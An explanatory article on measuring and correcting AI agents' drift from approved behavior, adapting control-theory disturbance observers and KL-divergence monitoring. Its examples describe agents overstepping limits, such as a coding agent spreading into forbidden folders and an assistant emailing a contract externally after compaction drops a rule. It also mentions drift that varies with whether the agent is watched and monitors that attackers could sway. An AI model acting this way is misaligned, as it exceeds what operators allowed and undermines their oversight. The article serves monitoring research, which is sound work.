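# Estimating an AI agent's drift from reference behavior while it is deployed

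## What drift is and what it can be measured against

In work on AI agents, drift is a lasting departure from the behavior that the agent's operator tested and approved. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix the date handling in one folder of a large code base and to leave the other folders alone. The agent does this for the first few hundred steps. Then a test fails because of a helper function in a neighboring folder, so the agent corrects the helper. This breaks two files that use the helper, so the agent edits those too, and an hour later it is rewriting configuration files that nobody mentioned. Each step has a sensible reason, but the last fifty steps show the agent doing a different job from the one it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gives a nearly identical example, of an agent that starts within its assigned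 files and gradually expands into forbidden directories, as a practical reason to study drift.

### Terms

Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. A program called the scaffold sends the model a text, and the model replies with a request, such as to open a file or run the tests. The scaffold carries out the request, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This text, called the context, contains the instructions, conversation and tool results so far. It is divided into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

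Given the history so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so to every possible next action. These probabilities are the agent's policy. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) writes the policy as $P_\theta(y \mid x_{<t})$, the probability of output $y$ given everything before turn $t$, for a model with weights $\theta$. Even if the weights haven't changed since testing, the probability of a forbidden edit can rise because the history has changed.

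Every model has a maximum context length, called its context window. Agents usually get around this limit through compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in today's coding agents, the scaffold typically waits until the context fills 90 to 95 percent of the window, asks the model to summarize its work, discards the old context and starts a new one from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also keeps the five files it accessed most recently. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Compaction* describes a version in which the server compacts the context once it passes a token threshold and returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to read. An operator therefore cannot inspect the item to see whether a particular rule survived.

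The word "drift" has no settled meaning in this literature. Arike and colleagues use it to mean a tendency to deviate from an original objective over time. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean behavior that diverges from the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the context. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as drifting once a single action exceeds what the agent is permitted to do, provided no attacker caused it. The broadest useful sense is a persistent departure of behavior from a reference during deployment, whatever its cause. Under this definition, a single stray edit is an error that counts as drift only if such edits persist, for example over fifty steps.

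Persistent drift need not be permanent. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* that an agent can leave its task, return to it for a few steps and leave again. The choice of score determines whether earlier lapses still count after the agent returns. Arike and colleagues add up an agent's investments over a whole simulated trading run, so early lapses keep counting. Menon and colleagues score the state of the portfolio at each time step, so the score can return to zero if the agent corrects itself.

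### Three causes

One cause of drift is the context itself. As it grows, models recall its contents less accurately, which Anthropic calls "context rot", so a rule can still be present but have less influence. Compaction can remove the rule altogether. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant with a standing rule never to email anyone outside the company. When someone asks it to forward a draft contract to an external lawyer, it refuses. Thousands of tokens later, the scaffold compacts the history into a summary that records the state of the task but omits the rule. When the assistant gets the same request again, it sends the contract. The model and the request are the same both times, so the missing rule explains the change.

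Rules are more exposed to this than work in progress. Salle and colleagues observe that an agent can reopen its files from disk, while an instruction such as "don't touch this" may exist only in the context. The developer's instruction to stay in one folder is of that kind.

Inputs can also change. For example, the user may switch from English to Swahili, the work may move into specialized financial documents, or a web page may contain an attacker's hidden instruction. *Agent Drift* (2026) distinguishes between this shift in inputs, the clutter of a long context, and self-reinforcement, in which an agent's outputs return as its inputs and one needlessly long answer leads to another. Drift is harder to measure when inputs change, because different behavior is often the right response. A detector that registers only a difference in behavior can't distinguish proper adaptation from a fault.

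The remaining cause is a change to the model or to the service around it. Most operators rent a model from a provider, which can alter the weights, the system prompt, the safety classifiers or the routing of requests, or substitute another model in the middle of a session. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls such changes silent updates if they materially affect a deployed system's behavior and are not publicly disclosed. The model's name may stay the same, as when the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" while upgrading the model behind it. Some providers therefore offer fixed snapshots, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may still change the serving software, or the model itself, behind a version-pinned address.

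The right correction depends on what caused the drift. Restoring the lost rule would help Chen's office assistant but would do little about drift caused by new weights. If the cause is a poisoned document still in the mailbox, El Hamraoui and colleagues warn that restarting the agent from an earlier step only returns it to the document.

### Five kinds of reference

A transcript of one correct run is too narrow a standard, because two good runs can read files in a different order or reach the same final state through different tool calls. El Hamraoui and colleagues therefore compare a run with the whole set of runs that are faithful to the task. In their definition, drift starts at step $d$ if the run matches at least one member of the set before $d$ but cannot keep matching any member from $d$ onward. The definition is sound, but nobody can apply it directly because the full set of faithful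 runs for a new task is not available. Researchers instead use roughly five kinds of substitutes.

Another model's policy can serve as the reference. Dongre and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the original goal and the tested model's history, then compare the two models' token probabilities turn by turn. Such a reference yields a prediction for any situation, including those that no past run reached. However, the method requires token probabilities, which many services withhold. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that 23 percent of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return them on request. The comparison also misses any mistake that both models make and counts harmless differences in style as deviation. Dongre and colleagues therefore treat GPT-4.1 as a point of comparison, without claiming that it is correct.

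An alternative is to compare the model with itself in a different context. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) copies a long coding session at a chosen step, asks the copy an unrelated question and then discards the copy, so the real session is unaffected. It also asks the same model the same question after filler text with the same length and turn structure. A difference between the answers then reflects the session's content rather than its length. *DriftGuard* (2026) applies a similar comparison to actions. It compares the agent's next tool call under its original memory and under an altered one, checking for differences in the tool, its arguments and the structure of execution.

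Comparing the agent with a copy of itself in a fresh context takes extra model calls and the ability to copy or rebuild a context, but no access to weights. The comparison may miss a silent model update, which changes both copies alike, or a bad habit the model had from the start. A fresh context also lacks what the agent has properly learned. If the developer widened the task beyond the original folder at step 200, a copy with only the original instruction will stay in that folder, and the difference between the two won't indicate a fault.

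Drift can be measured against statistics of past healthy runs using only logs. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, records the text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, the tool call and the time taken at each step, and fits a predictor to healthy runs alone. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, uses a simpler reference, a fixed snapshot of the agent's first 50 steps. In one of Fernandez's simulations, two read-only tools account for 72 percent of calls at the start and 26 percent near the end, although every call stays on the permitted list. Arike and colleagues compare each run with a baseline run of the same agent without outside pressure. If the agent puts 80 percent of its budget into investments that fit the goal in the baseline run and 60 percent in the tested run, the drift score is 0.2.

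Such statistics miss wrong content that has a normal form. For example, an invented figure in the right column of a report doesn't change the pattern of tool calls. The statistics also depend on the model, and Dubey finds that a monitor calibrated on one model has to be recalibrated before it is useful on another. Using a snapshot of early behavior as the reference also assumes that the early behavior was good.

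A written specification is the easiest reference to use, and it seems the obvious choice for the coding agent. A rule against writing outside the folder would have caught the first edit to the helper function. Cao and colleagues formalize such a boundary in four parts (the data an agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may go on) and check every action against it, which requires only a list of the agent's actions.

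A complete and accurate boundary is hard to write. Users rarely list what is off-limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so agents have to infer most of it. Rules about which files an agent may edit don't prevent unwanted edits inside permitted files, such as the changes to function signatures and to the documentation inside the code that *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) mentions. A boundary can also be too strict. The agent may discover that a correct fix requires a file outside its limits, and *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) asks whether it should then stop, request an extension, or revise the boundary and record why. Some drift, such as the shift in Fernandez's simulation, breaks no rule.

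The last kind of reference comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) take, for each of three models, the difference between its average activations when it answers as an ordinary assistant and when it answers in the role of other characters. This difference gives a direction, the assistant axis, and an observer can compare the model's position along it with a normal range as a conversation proceeds. In practice, only the model's provider or someone running an open-weight model has the access to activations that this requires.

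A model can stay well inside that range and still do the wrong thing, such as rewriting the wrong folder while otherwise behaving like an ordinary assistant. It can also fall outside the range without having drifted. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) finds that a threshold calibrated on English does not fit the same model's default state in other languages, so a change of language alone can look like drift.

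Each reference misses different kinds of drift, which is an argument for using more than one. A fresh copy of the context cannot reveal a silent update, for example, but the update may well show up in the run statistics.

### Residuals, false alarms and delay

Whatever the reference, a monitor works with the residual, the difference between what the reference predicts and what the agent does. Suppose that the coding agent may read files anywhere but edit only in its folder, and that in past healthy runs it opened an outside file on one step in ten. In a block of 20 steps the reference then predicts two such openings. An invented run, in which drift begins right after step 80, might go like this:

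| Steps | Predicted | Observed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 21–40 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 41–60 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 61–80 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 81–100 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 101–120 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| 121–140 | 2 | 6 | +4 |

The operator has to choose a threshold for the residual, above which the monitor raises an alarm. With a threshold of 3, the alarm comes at step 140. The detection delay, the number of steps between the start of drift and the alarm, is then 60. Lowering the threshold to 2 moves the alarm to step 120 and cuts the delay to 40.

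The faster setting raises more false alarms, because healthy runs vary too. If each healthy step has the same independent one-in-ten chance of opening an outside file, about 8 in 100 healthy runs of this length will set off the slower alarm at some point, and about 27 in 100 will set off the faster one. The false-alarm budget is the rate of such alarms that the operator accepts. With a budget of 10 in 100, the operator can use the slower setting but not the faster one. Dubey sets the threshold on the same principle, using the highest score reached in each of a set of healthy runs. Dubey also divides each residual by the usual size of the prediction error, so that a quantity doesn't trigger alarms just because it is naturally erratic.

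Counting opened files gives a crude measure of drift. When the reference is a full policy, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible output, it takes the logarithm of the agent's probability divided by the reference's, then averages these values, weighting each by how likely the agent is to produce that output. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree exactly and grows as the agent favors outputs that are unlikely under the reference.

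An agent can do a lot in sixty steps. A scaffold can roll back the agent's message history, but, as El Hamraoui and colleagues stress, this does not undo what the agent has already done to the outside world, and some actions cannot be reversed. A correction based on a false alarm also does damage, because it interrupts an agent that was doing its job. Control engineers face the same problem with machines and use an algorithm called a disturbance observer, which infers from the residual whatever is pushing a machine off its predicted course so that a controller can cancel it. For an AI agent, the question is whether an operator can estimate the deviation during the run, soon enough and accurately enough to correct it.

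## How a disturbance observer works and what it assumes

A robot arm's controller sends current to a motor, and a model of the motor predicts how fast the shaft will turn. When the arm picks up a heavy part, the shaft turns more slowly than predicted. Most machines have no sensor to measure the extra load, so a disturbance observer calculates it from the difference between the predicted and measured speeds. The controller then adds enough current to offset the load.

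The disturbance observer was developed after the optimal controllers of the 1960s, which worked well on an exact model of a machine, often failed on the machine itself (Sariyildiz, Oboe and Ohnishi, *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control and Its Applications*, 2019). In 1968 C. D. Johnson made a controller more robust by using estimates of constant disturbances, and in 1970 he extended the approach to other disturbances. Practicing engineers made little use of these designs because they were complicated and assumed the model was correct. In 1983 Kouhei Ohnishi proposed the disturbance observer for a servo motor. His design was simpler, and engineers could tell from it how fast a disturbance the observer could follow.

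Ohnishi's most important step came in 1987. Until then the observer had estimated only outside forces. Ohnishi combined those forces and every error in the model into one fictitious disturbance, and showed on a robot arm that a simple linear model was then good enough for a complicated nonlinear machine. *Disturbance observer-based control and related methods* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2015) describes a family of techniques that do the same. Panasonic has built a disturbance observer into a series of its motor drives.

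Lumping is also the reason to consider the method for AI agents. An operator who notices drift seldom knows its cause, and a lumped estimate doesn't require that knowledge. But the estimate doesn't reveal the cause either. That matters little for a motor, where extra current offsets friction and a heavy load equally well, but the right correction for an agent depends on the cause.

### From residual to correction

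Engineers call the system under control the plant, and the simplified description from which they compute its expected behavior the nominal model. Kim and Chen (2026), in *Finite Global H∞ Optimization of the Q-Filter Time Constant for Nominal-Response Recovery*, write out the standard design. The plant $P$ turns the command $u$ plus an unknown disturbance $d$ into a measured output $y$:

$$y = P(u + d)$$

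The observer runs the nominal model $P_n$ backward, from the measured output to the input that would have produced it. It then subtracts the command that the controller really sent. What remains is the residual, expressed in the units of the command. A filter $Q$ smooths the residual into an estimate of the disturbance:

$$\hat d = Q\,(P_n^{-1}y - u)$$

The controller subtracts $\hat d$ from its next command. $Q$ is a low-pass filter that lets slow changes through and damps fast ones, which keeps much of the measurement noise out of the correction. The filter also makes the calculation possible, because a shaft takes a moment to respond to a current, and an exact inversion would need the speed a moment from now.

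If the nominal model is exact, the residual before filtering equals $d$. The filter then determines how much of the disturbance gets through. Engineers measure this by the sensitivity $S$, the ratio of the disturbance's effect with the observer to its effect without it, and for an exact model

$$S = 1 - Q$$

When a disturbance is slow, $Q$ is close to 1, so $S$ is close to 0 and the correction removes nearly all of it. When a disturbance is very fast, $Q$ is close to 0 and the observer has almost no effect.

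If the model is wrong, Kim and Chen's equations give

$$P_n^{-1}y - u = d + (P_n^{-1}P - 1)(u + d)$$

The second term comes from model error. It depends on the command $u$, which already includes the last correction, so the observer is partly estimating an effect of its own output. This is harmless when the model error is small.

*Disturbance Observer* (Shim, 2021) describes the observer as an inner loop around the plant, with an ordinary controller in an outer loop around both. The outer controller does the job, such as moving a robot arm to a position, and its designer can treat the plant as if it behaved like the nominal model. For an AI agent, the outer loop would be the task, and the inner loop would keep the agent behaving as it did in testing.

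How good the estimate is depends on the observer gain $L$, which sets how strongly each new residual moves the estimate. For an observer with a measured state, Sariyildiz and colleagues show that the error $e = \hat d - d$ obeys $\dot e = -Le - \dot d$, where a dot stands for the rate of change. From this they derive the bound

$$\|e(t)\| \le \lambda e^{-L(t-t_0)}\,\|e(t_0)\| + \frac{\lambda}{L}\,\delta$$

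Here $\delta$ is the fastest rate at which the disturbance changes and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The first term is the initial error, which decays exponentially. The second term remains as long as the disturbance keeps changing, so the error converges to zero only if the disturbance is constant. Doubling the gain halves the second term.

### A worked example

A single number is enough to see all of this happen. Let $x(t)$ be a system's deviation from its intended behavior at step $t$, and suppose that

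$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t) + d(t)$$

where $a$ is the share of the deviation that carries over to the next step. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Sim-to-Real Mismatch Through Sampling-Based Disturbance Observers*, introduce their own method with almost the same example, in which $a = 1$.

The nominal model predicts $a\,x(t) + u(t)$. After the step, the residual is $r(t) = x(t+1) - a\,x(t) - u(t)$, which equals $d(t)$ if the model is right. The observer moves its estimate part of the way toward the residual:

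$$\hat d(t+1) = \hat d(t) + L\,[\,r(t) - \hat d(t)\,]$$

With $L = 0.3$, an initial estimate of zero and a constant disturbance of 0.2, each step closes 30 percent of the gap between the estimate and the disturbance. The estimates after the first five steps are 0.060, 0.102, 0.131, 0.152 and 0.166, so the last is 83 percent of the true value.

The effect on the system depends on $a$. With $a = 0.9$ and no correction, $x$ rises toward 2 and reaches 1.76 after 20 steps. If the controller sets $u(t) = -\hat d(t)$, $x$ peaks at 0.42 at the fifth step and falls to 0.12 by the twentieth. The peak comes from the part of the disturbance that the controller did not cancel while the estimate was still converging. The observer never removes that part, so its effect on $x$ fades only because $a$ is less than 1.

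If the disturbance grows by 0.01 at every step, the estimate settles at a constant distance behind it, $0.01/0.3 \approx 0.033$, as the second term of the error bound suggests. Even this small lag holds $x$ at about 0.33 for as long as the disturbance keeps growing. A second-order observer, which also estimates the disturbance's rate of change, would follow this growth with no lasting lag, but it is more sensitive to noise.

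The gain should not be very high because a higher gain makes the estimate noisier. If each residual contains independent noise with variance $s^2$, the estimate's variance settles at $s^2L/(2-L)$, which increases with $L$.

| Gain $L$ | Estimate of a constant 0.2 after five steps | Lag behind a ramp of 0.01 per step | Noise variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.100 | 0.05 $s^2$ |
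| 0.3 | 0.166 | 0.033 | 0.18 $s^2$ |
| 0.6 | 0.198 | 0.017 | 0.43 $s^2$ |
| 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 1.00 $s^2$ |

A low gain averages over many residuals, so the noise mostly cancels, but residuals from before the disturbance make the estimate slow to adjust. At a gain of 1, the estimate is the latest residual, including its noise.

The noise is severe for an agent. When healthy, the coding agent opens a file outside its folder on one step in ten, so each step yields a 0 or a 1, with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With $L = 0.3$, the estimate would fluctuate by about 0.13 on a healthy run, which is more than the change if drift began with a rise from 0.1 to 0.2, as it might. Lowering the gain to 0.02 cuts the fluctuation to 0.03, but the estimate then needs about 50 steps to reflect most of the change. A richer signal than a count of opened files would help, but the trade-off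 between noise and speed would remain.

### What else limits the speed

Measurement noise limits how fast an engineer can make the observer. *Determination of Bandwidth of Q-filter in Disturbance Observers* (Kim and Shim, 2025) shows that without noise, the observer can be made as fast as desired for plants whose models have stable inverses. With noise, the filter's time constant (roughly, the time it averages over) has a lower limit as well as an upper one, and Kim and Shim can guarantee the desired performance only if the noise stays below a threshold. Better sensors reduce this noise, but they don't remove other limits.

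One is the waterbed effect. Pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another, and suppressing disturbances at some frequencies tends to amplify them at others. Sariyildiz and Ohnishi (2019), in *A Guide to Design Disturbance Observer*, derive the limits on an observer's speed from a result known as the Bode integral:

$$\int_0^\infty \log|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = 0$$

The logarithm of the sensitivity is negative at frequencies $\omega$ where the observer suppresses a disturbance and positive where it amplifies one. Since the total over all frequencies is zero, suppression at low frequencies must be balanced by amplification at others. This constraint doesn't apply to a first-order observer on an ideal plant, but it does apply to higher-order observers and plants with delay. In practice, even the filter on a speed sensor is enough to make it apply.

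The worked example has the effect too, because its estimate is always one step old. If the disturbance alternates between +1 and −1, the estimate at a gain of $L = 0.3$ always has the wrong sign, and the correction makes the disturbance 18 percent larger. A gain of 0.6 makes it 43 percent larger, and a gain of 1 doubles it. With $L = 0.3$, the observer amplifies any oscillation with a period shorter than about 11 steps. Such an observer would work badly on an agent that repeatedly leaves its task for a few steps and then returns, because much of the correction would arrive while the agent was behaving properly.

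Delay makes matters worse. If the plant responds late and the nominal model omits the delay, the observer counts the missing response as a new disturbance and corrects for it again. For a first-order observer whose model is otherwise exact, Sariyildiz and Ohnishi's formula implies that the loop becomes unstable once gain times delay exceeds $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. A delay of 10 seconds therefore limits the gain to 0.157 per second. If the observer accounts for the delay, the loop stays stable but the correction is out of date. In the worked example, a monitor that scores the agent's steps 20 steps late would lag the ramp by 0.233 instead of 0.033.

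Some plants also have an unstable inverse, which means that errors grow when the observer works backward from output to input. For example, suppose a plant follows $y(t+1) = w(t) - 2w(t-1)$, where $w$ is the total input. The observer has to compute $w(t) = y(t+1) + 2w(t-1)$, so any error in one step's answer doubles in the next. An error of 0.01 grows to more than 10 in ten steps. The response of such a plant typically starts in the wrong direction before it turns the right way. Sariyildiz and Ohnishi replace the model with an approximation that has a stable inverse, and show that the observer's speed still has an upper limit. Kim and Chen study a family of possible plants, some with unstable inverses. The best time constant is about 0.036, and every smaller one within the same stable range gives a worse result in the worst case.

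An agent could easily respond to a correction in the wrong direction at first. If the coding agent is told to undo its edits outside the folder, it has to edit those files again to restore them. A monitor that counts outside edits would register a surge right after the correction, and a fast observer would respond by correcting harder.

The observer's speed sometimes has a lower limit too. If the plant is unstable, meaning that a deviation grows unless something stops it ($a$ greater than 1 in the worked example), a slow observer falls further and further behind. Self-reinforcing drift would behave this way. An operator might then need an observer fast enough to keep up with the growth but slow enough to average out the noise, and there may be no gain that does both.

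### The assumptions and their counterparts in an agent

The equations depend on five assumptions. For a motor, most of them follow from physics or from the choice of sensors. Each has a rough counterpart for an AI agent, but few of those counterparts are guaranteed by design.

| Assumption | Counterpart in an agent | Does it hold by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| The nominal model is good | A reference that predicts what a healthy agent would do next | No. The operator has to build one and check it on the task |
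| Sensors measure the state | A record of everything that determines the next action | Partly. The scaffold holds the text, but not the provider's settings or the outside world |
| The disturbance acts through the same channel as the correction | Drift that enters through the context, where most corrections also go | For a lost rule, yes. For new weights or completed actions, no |
| The disturbance changes at a bounded rate | Drift that builds up over many steps | No. Compaction or a model update can change behavior in a single step |
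| The disturbance does not respond to the observer | Drift that stays the same whether or not anyone monitors and corrects it | No. The model conditions on any correction written into its context |

The nominal model can be crude, within limits. *PACE* (2026), a controller for robot locomotion, treats changes in payload, shifts of the center of mass, worn actuators and outside forces as one disturbance per joint, and a simplified model was sufficient on the real robot. But active disturbance rejection control, a related method that Han developed in the 1990s, uses almost no information about the plant, and Sariyildiz and colleagues warn that stability can suffer badly when noise or slow sampling prevents the observer from compensating for what the model leaves out.

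The worked example shows that getting the sign of the correction's effect wrong is more dangerous than getting its size wrong. Suppose the correction really has the effect $b\,u(t)$, while the model takes $b$ to be 1. The estimate then settles at $d/b$, which is wrong as a measurement but still cancels the disturbance exactly. With $L = 0.3$, this works even if the correction is six times as strong as the model assumes. If $b$ is negative, however, the estimate grows without limit and every correction adds to the deviation. For a motor the sign is known, because more current gives more torque. No such law holds for a reminder in an agent's context. The reminder might strengthen the rule or draw the agent's attention to the forbidden files, and the operator would have to find out which by experiment.

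Agents satisfy the measurement assumption better than the others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) defines an agent's state as its full context window plus any persistent memory, and points out that the model receives only the part of this state that the harness (or scaffold) passes to it. An operator who runs the scaffold can therefore log more of the state than the model receives, without sensor noise. The operator can log less when the model is rented, because the provider hides part of the state. The agent also responds to the outside world, and a complete record of the context doesn't show that somebody else has edited a file since the agent last read it.

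Engineers call a disturbance matched if it acts through the same channel as the control input. A heavy load on a motor's shaft is matched, because load and motor both act on the shaft as torque. The closest equivalent in an agent is a rule lost from the context, since the operator can put it back. New weights change how the model responds to every context, so there may be no text that restores the old behavior. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reports a theorem about a single attention layer, the component in which a model relates tokens to one another. The theorem gives a condition under which no choice of $k$ added tokens can produce a desired output. The limit loosens in proportion to $k$, so a longer prompt may produce outputs that a shorter one can't. The theorem doesn't cover a whole model, but it suggests that there is a limit to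 what added text can correct. Added text also can't undo what the agent has already done. El Hamraoui and colleagues handle completed actions separately, by listing the write operations that the agent carried out while it was drifting.

Even for matched drift, it isn't obvious what subtracting the estimate would mean for an AI agent. In a motor, the estimate can be subtracted from the command because both are currents, but an agent's instructions are text, and there is no way to subtract "opens outside files 10 percentage points too often" from text. Someone with access to the numerical scores that the model gives each token could subtract from those instead. If a reference policy supplies its own scores, the disturbance is the difference between the two sets. Removing all of it leaves exactly the reference policy, so the operator might as well have run the reference model from the start.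 An observer is worth having only if it removes less than the full difference, for example a slowly updated average of it. That would remove a persistent tilt toward certain actions and leave the rest of the agent's behavior alone.

Sudden changes are less of a problem than they may appear from the table, because the observer recovers from them. After a jump, the first term of the error bound dominates, and the estimate converges on the new value as it did on the constant 0.2. Correction is poor until it does. The scaffold compacts the context itself, so it could raise the gain for a few steps when it does so, but it couldn't time this for a silent update because it gets no signal that one has happened.

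The last assumption is the most doubtful. Some dependence on the observer is normal even in a machine, because the lumped disturbance includes the effects of past corrections whenever the model is imperfect. The theory allows for this as long as the plant's response to a correction is fixed and not too far from the model. A language model's response to a correction depends on the wording and the rest of the context, including earlier corrections, so the tenth reminder may not have the same effect as the first. Deviation that depends on whether anyone is watching is even harder to handle, because part of it may not appear in the measured outputs.

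### Control theory applied to language models

Control theorists have studied language models a good deal, but mostly for purposes other than estimating drift. A February 2026 survey by Nosrati and colleagues divides the work into three lines. In the first, engineers use language models to design controllers, for example to choose the settings of an industrial regulator. In the second, they use ideas from control theory to shape what a model writes. In the third, they analyze the model itself as a dynamical system, with the same methods they use to decide whether a machine is stable and whether its inputs can steer it.

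The survey's formal description of a language model fits an agent fairly well. The state is the whole sequence of tokens so far. At each step, either the controller adds a token of its choice or the model draws the next one from its probabilities. Unlike a motor's state, this state grows with every token and so never returns to an earlier value. A motor shaft passes through the same speed many times, so an engineer can check the nominal model there repeatedly. To measure an agent a second time in the same state, an operator has to copy the context and run the copy.

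In this picture, prompting is control without feedback, because the operator fixes the input in advance and doesn't adjust it to the result. Editing the weights changes the plant itself. Steering methods, which add a correction to the model's activations as it generates text, come closer to feedback control. Most of these methods lack formal guarantees. The survey describes one exception, which moves an activation back by the smallest possible amount when it leaves a region that the designers have marked as safe. That guarantee depends on how accurately the probes mark the region, and the designers have to train the probes beforehand on labeled examples. Nosrati and colleagues judge that control with hard constraints and verifiable guarantees "remains largely unrealized".

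*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, October 2026) is a more mathematical overview and is further removed from deployment. It treats the layers of a neural network as the time steps of a control system and the weights as the control inputs, so training becomes a problem of choosing inputs in advance. This helps explain what networks can learn and why the tokens in transformers, the networks behind most language models, tend toward agreement. But these time steps all occur within a single pass through the network, while drift happens over hundreds of passes, usually with the weights fixed.

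A literature search up to December 2026 finds many observers for robots and apparently none for a language-model agent. An extended state observer treats the disturbance as an additional unknown state and estimates it along with the others. Searching for that term with "language model" finds work such as *Neural-ESO* (2026), which pairs an observer with a neural network to control robots. Searching for "active disturbance rejection" finds the same kind of work, since the extended state observer is its core component. An unknown input observer, in its usual form, estimates the state despite an unmeasured disturbance. *Data-Driven Observers Design for Descriptor Systems* (2026) draws this distinction, although some unknown input observers also recover the disturbance. The closest work on a language-model agent under this heading is by Fernandez, who proves that an estimator can recover an agent's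 deviation with a finite detection delay even when no rule violation appears. The estimator measures the deviation but doesn't cancel it.

*Gubernaut* (2026) has some of the parts of a disturbance observer. It treats a language model as a plant (the system being controlled) and uses closed-loop regulation to keep the model's output calm under hostile pressure. A second model appraises the conversation, and a small deterministic program uses the appraisal to set the agent's posture. Because the program never reads the conversation, an attacker can't manipulate it directly with a cleverly worded message. The appraising model does read the conversation, and its judgements vary from one run to the next, so the loop has a noisy sensor that an attacker could try to influence. The program uses feedback control, reacting to the agent's present condition without separately estimating what is disturbing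 it.

The open-source software *observer* (Malone, 2026) comes closer to a disturbance observer. It fits a simple linear model that predicts a language model's activations at each step from those at the step before. As the language model generates text, the software compares the predicted activations with the actual ones and damps the generation when the error is large. The linear predictor is therefore the nominal model, and the prediction error is the residual. However, the software uses the residual only to trigger damping and does not subtract it as an estimate of the disturbance. The predictor also describes how activations normally change from one token to the next, not whether the agent is doing the job it was given.

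The most promising approach may come from robotics. The standard observer needs a model it can run backward, and nobody can run a language model backward from an action to its cause. Zhu and colleagues avoid this requirement with an observer that draws a set of candidate disturbances, runs the model forward with each, and averages the candidates, giving the most weight to those whose predictions best match what happened. Because the observer only needs to run the model forward, it also works when the model is a neural network that has learned to predict images.

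In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a simulated arm had to reach a target while a constant hidden bias distorted its commands. The ordinary planner failed in all 20 trials. With the observer it succeeded in 19, and the average final error fell from 0.43 to 0.03 radians. Two established methods for coping with disturbances failed every time. The test favored the observer because it included only tasks that the planner could solve without the bias, and because the observer searched among disturbances of the same form as the real one.

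A version for agents would start from a list of candidate disturbances, such as "the rule about the folder is missing" or "the agent has adopted a wider goal". It would run a reference model on the same history under each candidate and check which one best predicts the agent's recent actions. Unlike a lumped number, the best match would indicate a likely cause, which would help in choosing a correction. Each estimate would require one extra model run per candidate. For the arm, Zhu and colleagues draw 256 candidates at every step. The method would also miss any kind of drift that isn't on the list.

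## Theory: divergence from a reference policy and the speed of detection

If the reference for an AI agent is a full policy, a monitor can compare the agent's next-token probabilities with the reference's at every token. KL divergence reduces the difference to one number and also limits how soon any monitor can detect drift.

### From one token to a whole run

Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $h$ the history so far. The divergence at one token is a sum over every token $a$ in the vocabulary:

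$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)}$$

Suppose the coding agent is choosing between two commands, one of which deletes a folder. The reference policy gives the delete command a 1 percent probability, and the agent gives it 50 percent. The divergence is then $0.5\ln 50 + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.96 - 0.34$, or about 1.6 nats.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret the divergence as the amount of evidence an observer can expect to gain that the agent's policy is acting, rather than the reference policy, when it is. At 1.6 nats, a typical choice multiplies the odds in favor of the agent's policy by about five.

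For a whole run, the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add. The divergence of a run of $T$ tokens is therefore the expected sum of the divergences $D_t$ at each token:

$$D_{\text{run}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t\Big]$$

Tool results add nothing to the sum because, after the same call, the tool returns any given result with the same probability under both policies, and the two probabilities cancel. One can also group the terms by conversation turn, as Dongre and colleagues do. The expectation covers only the histories that the agent itself reaches, so differences in situations it never enters don't count. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the divergence between two policies the same way.

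### The reference policy in training and in deployment

The idea of measuring a language model against a reference policy comes from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to earn a high score from a second model that predicts human preferences. A model that pursues this score too far starts to repeat itself, switch languages or write nonsense. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score $r_\theta$:

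$$r = r_\theta - \lambda\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference is usually the model before this stage of training, so the penalty keeps the new model near its starting point.

Training changes the weights and gives both models the same context, but during deployment the weights usually stay the same and the context changes. If a monitor gave the same context to the deployed model and an identical copy, the divergence would be zero however far the agent had drifted. The reference therefore has to be a different model, or the same model with a different context, such as one in which the operator has restored a lost rule.

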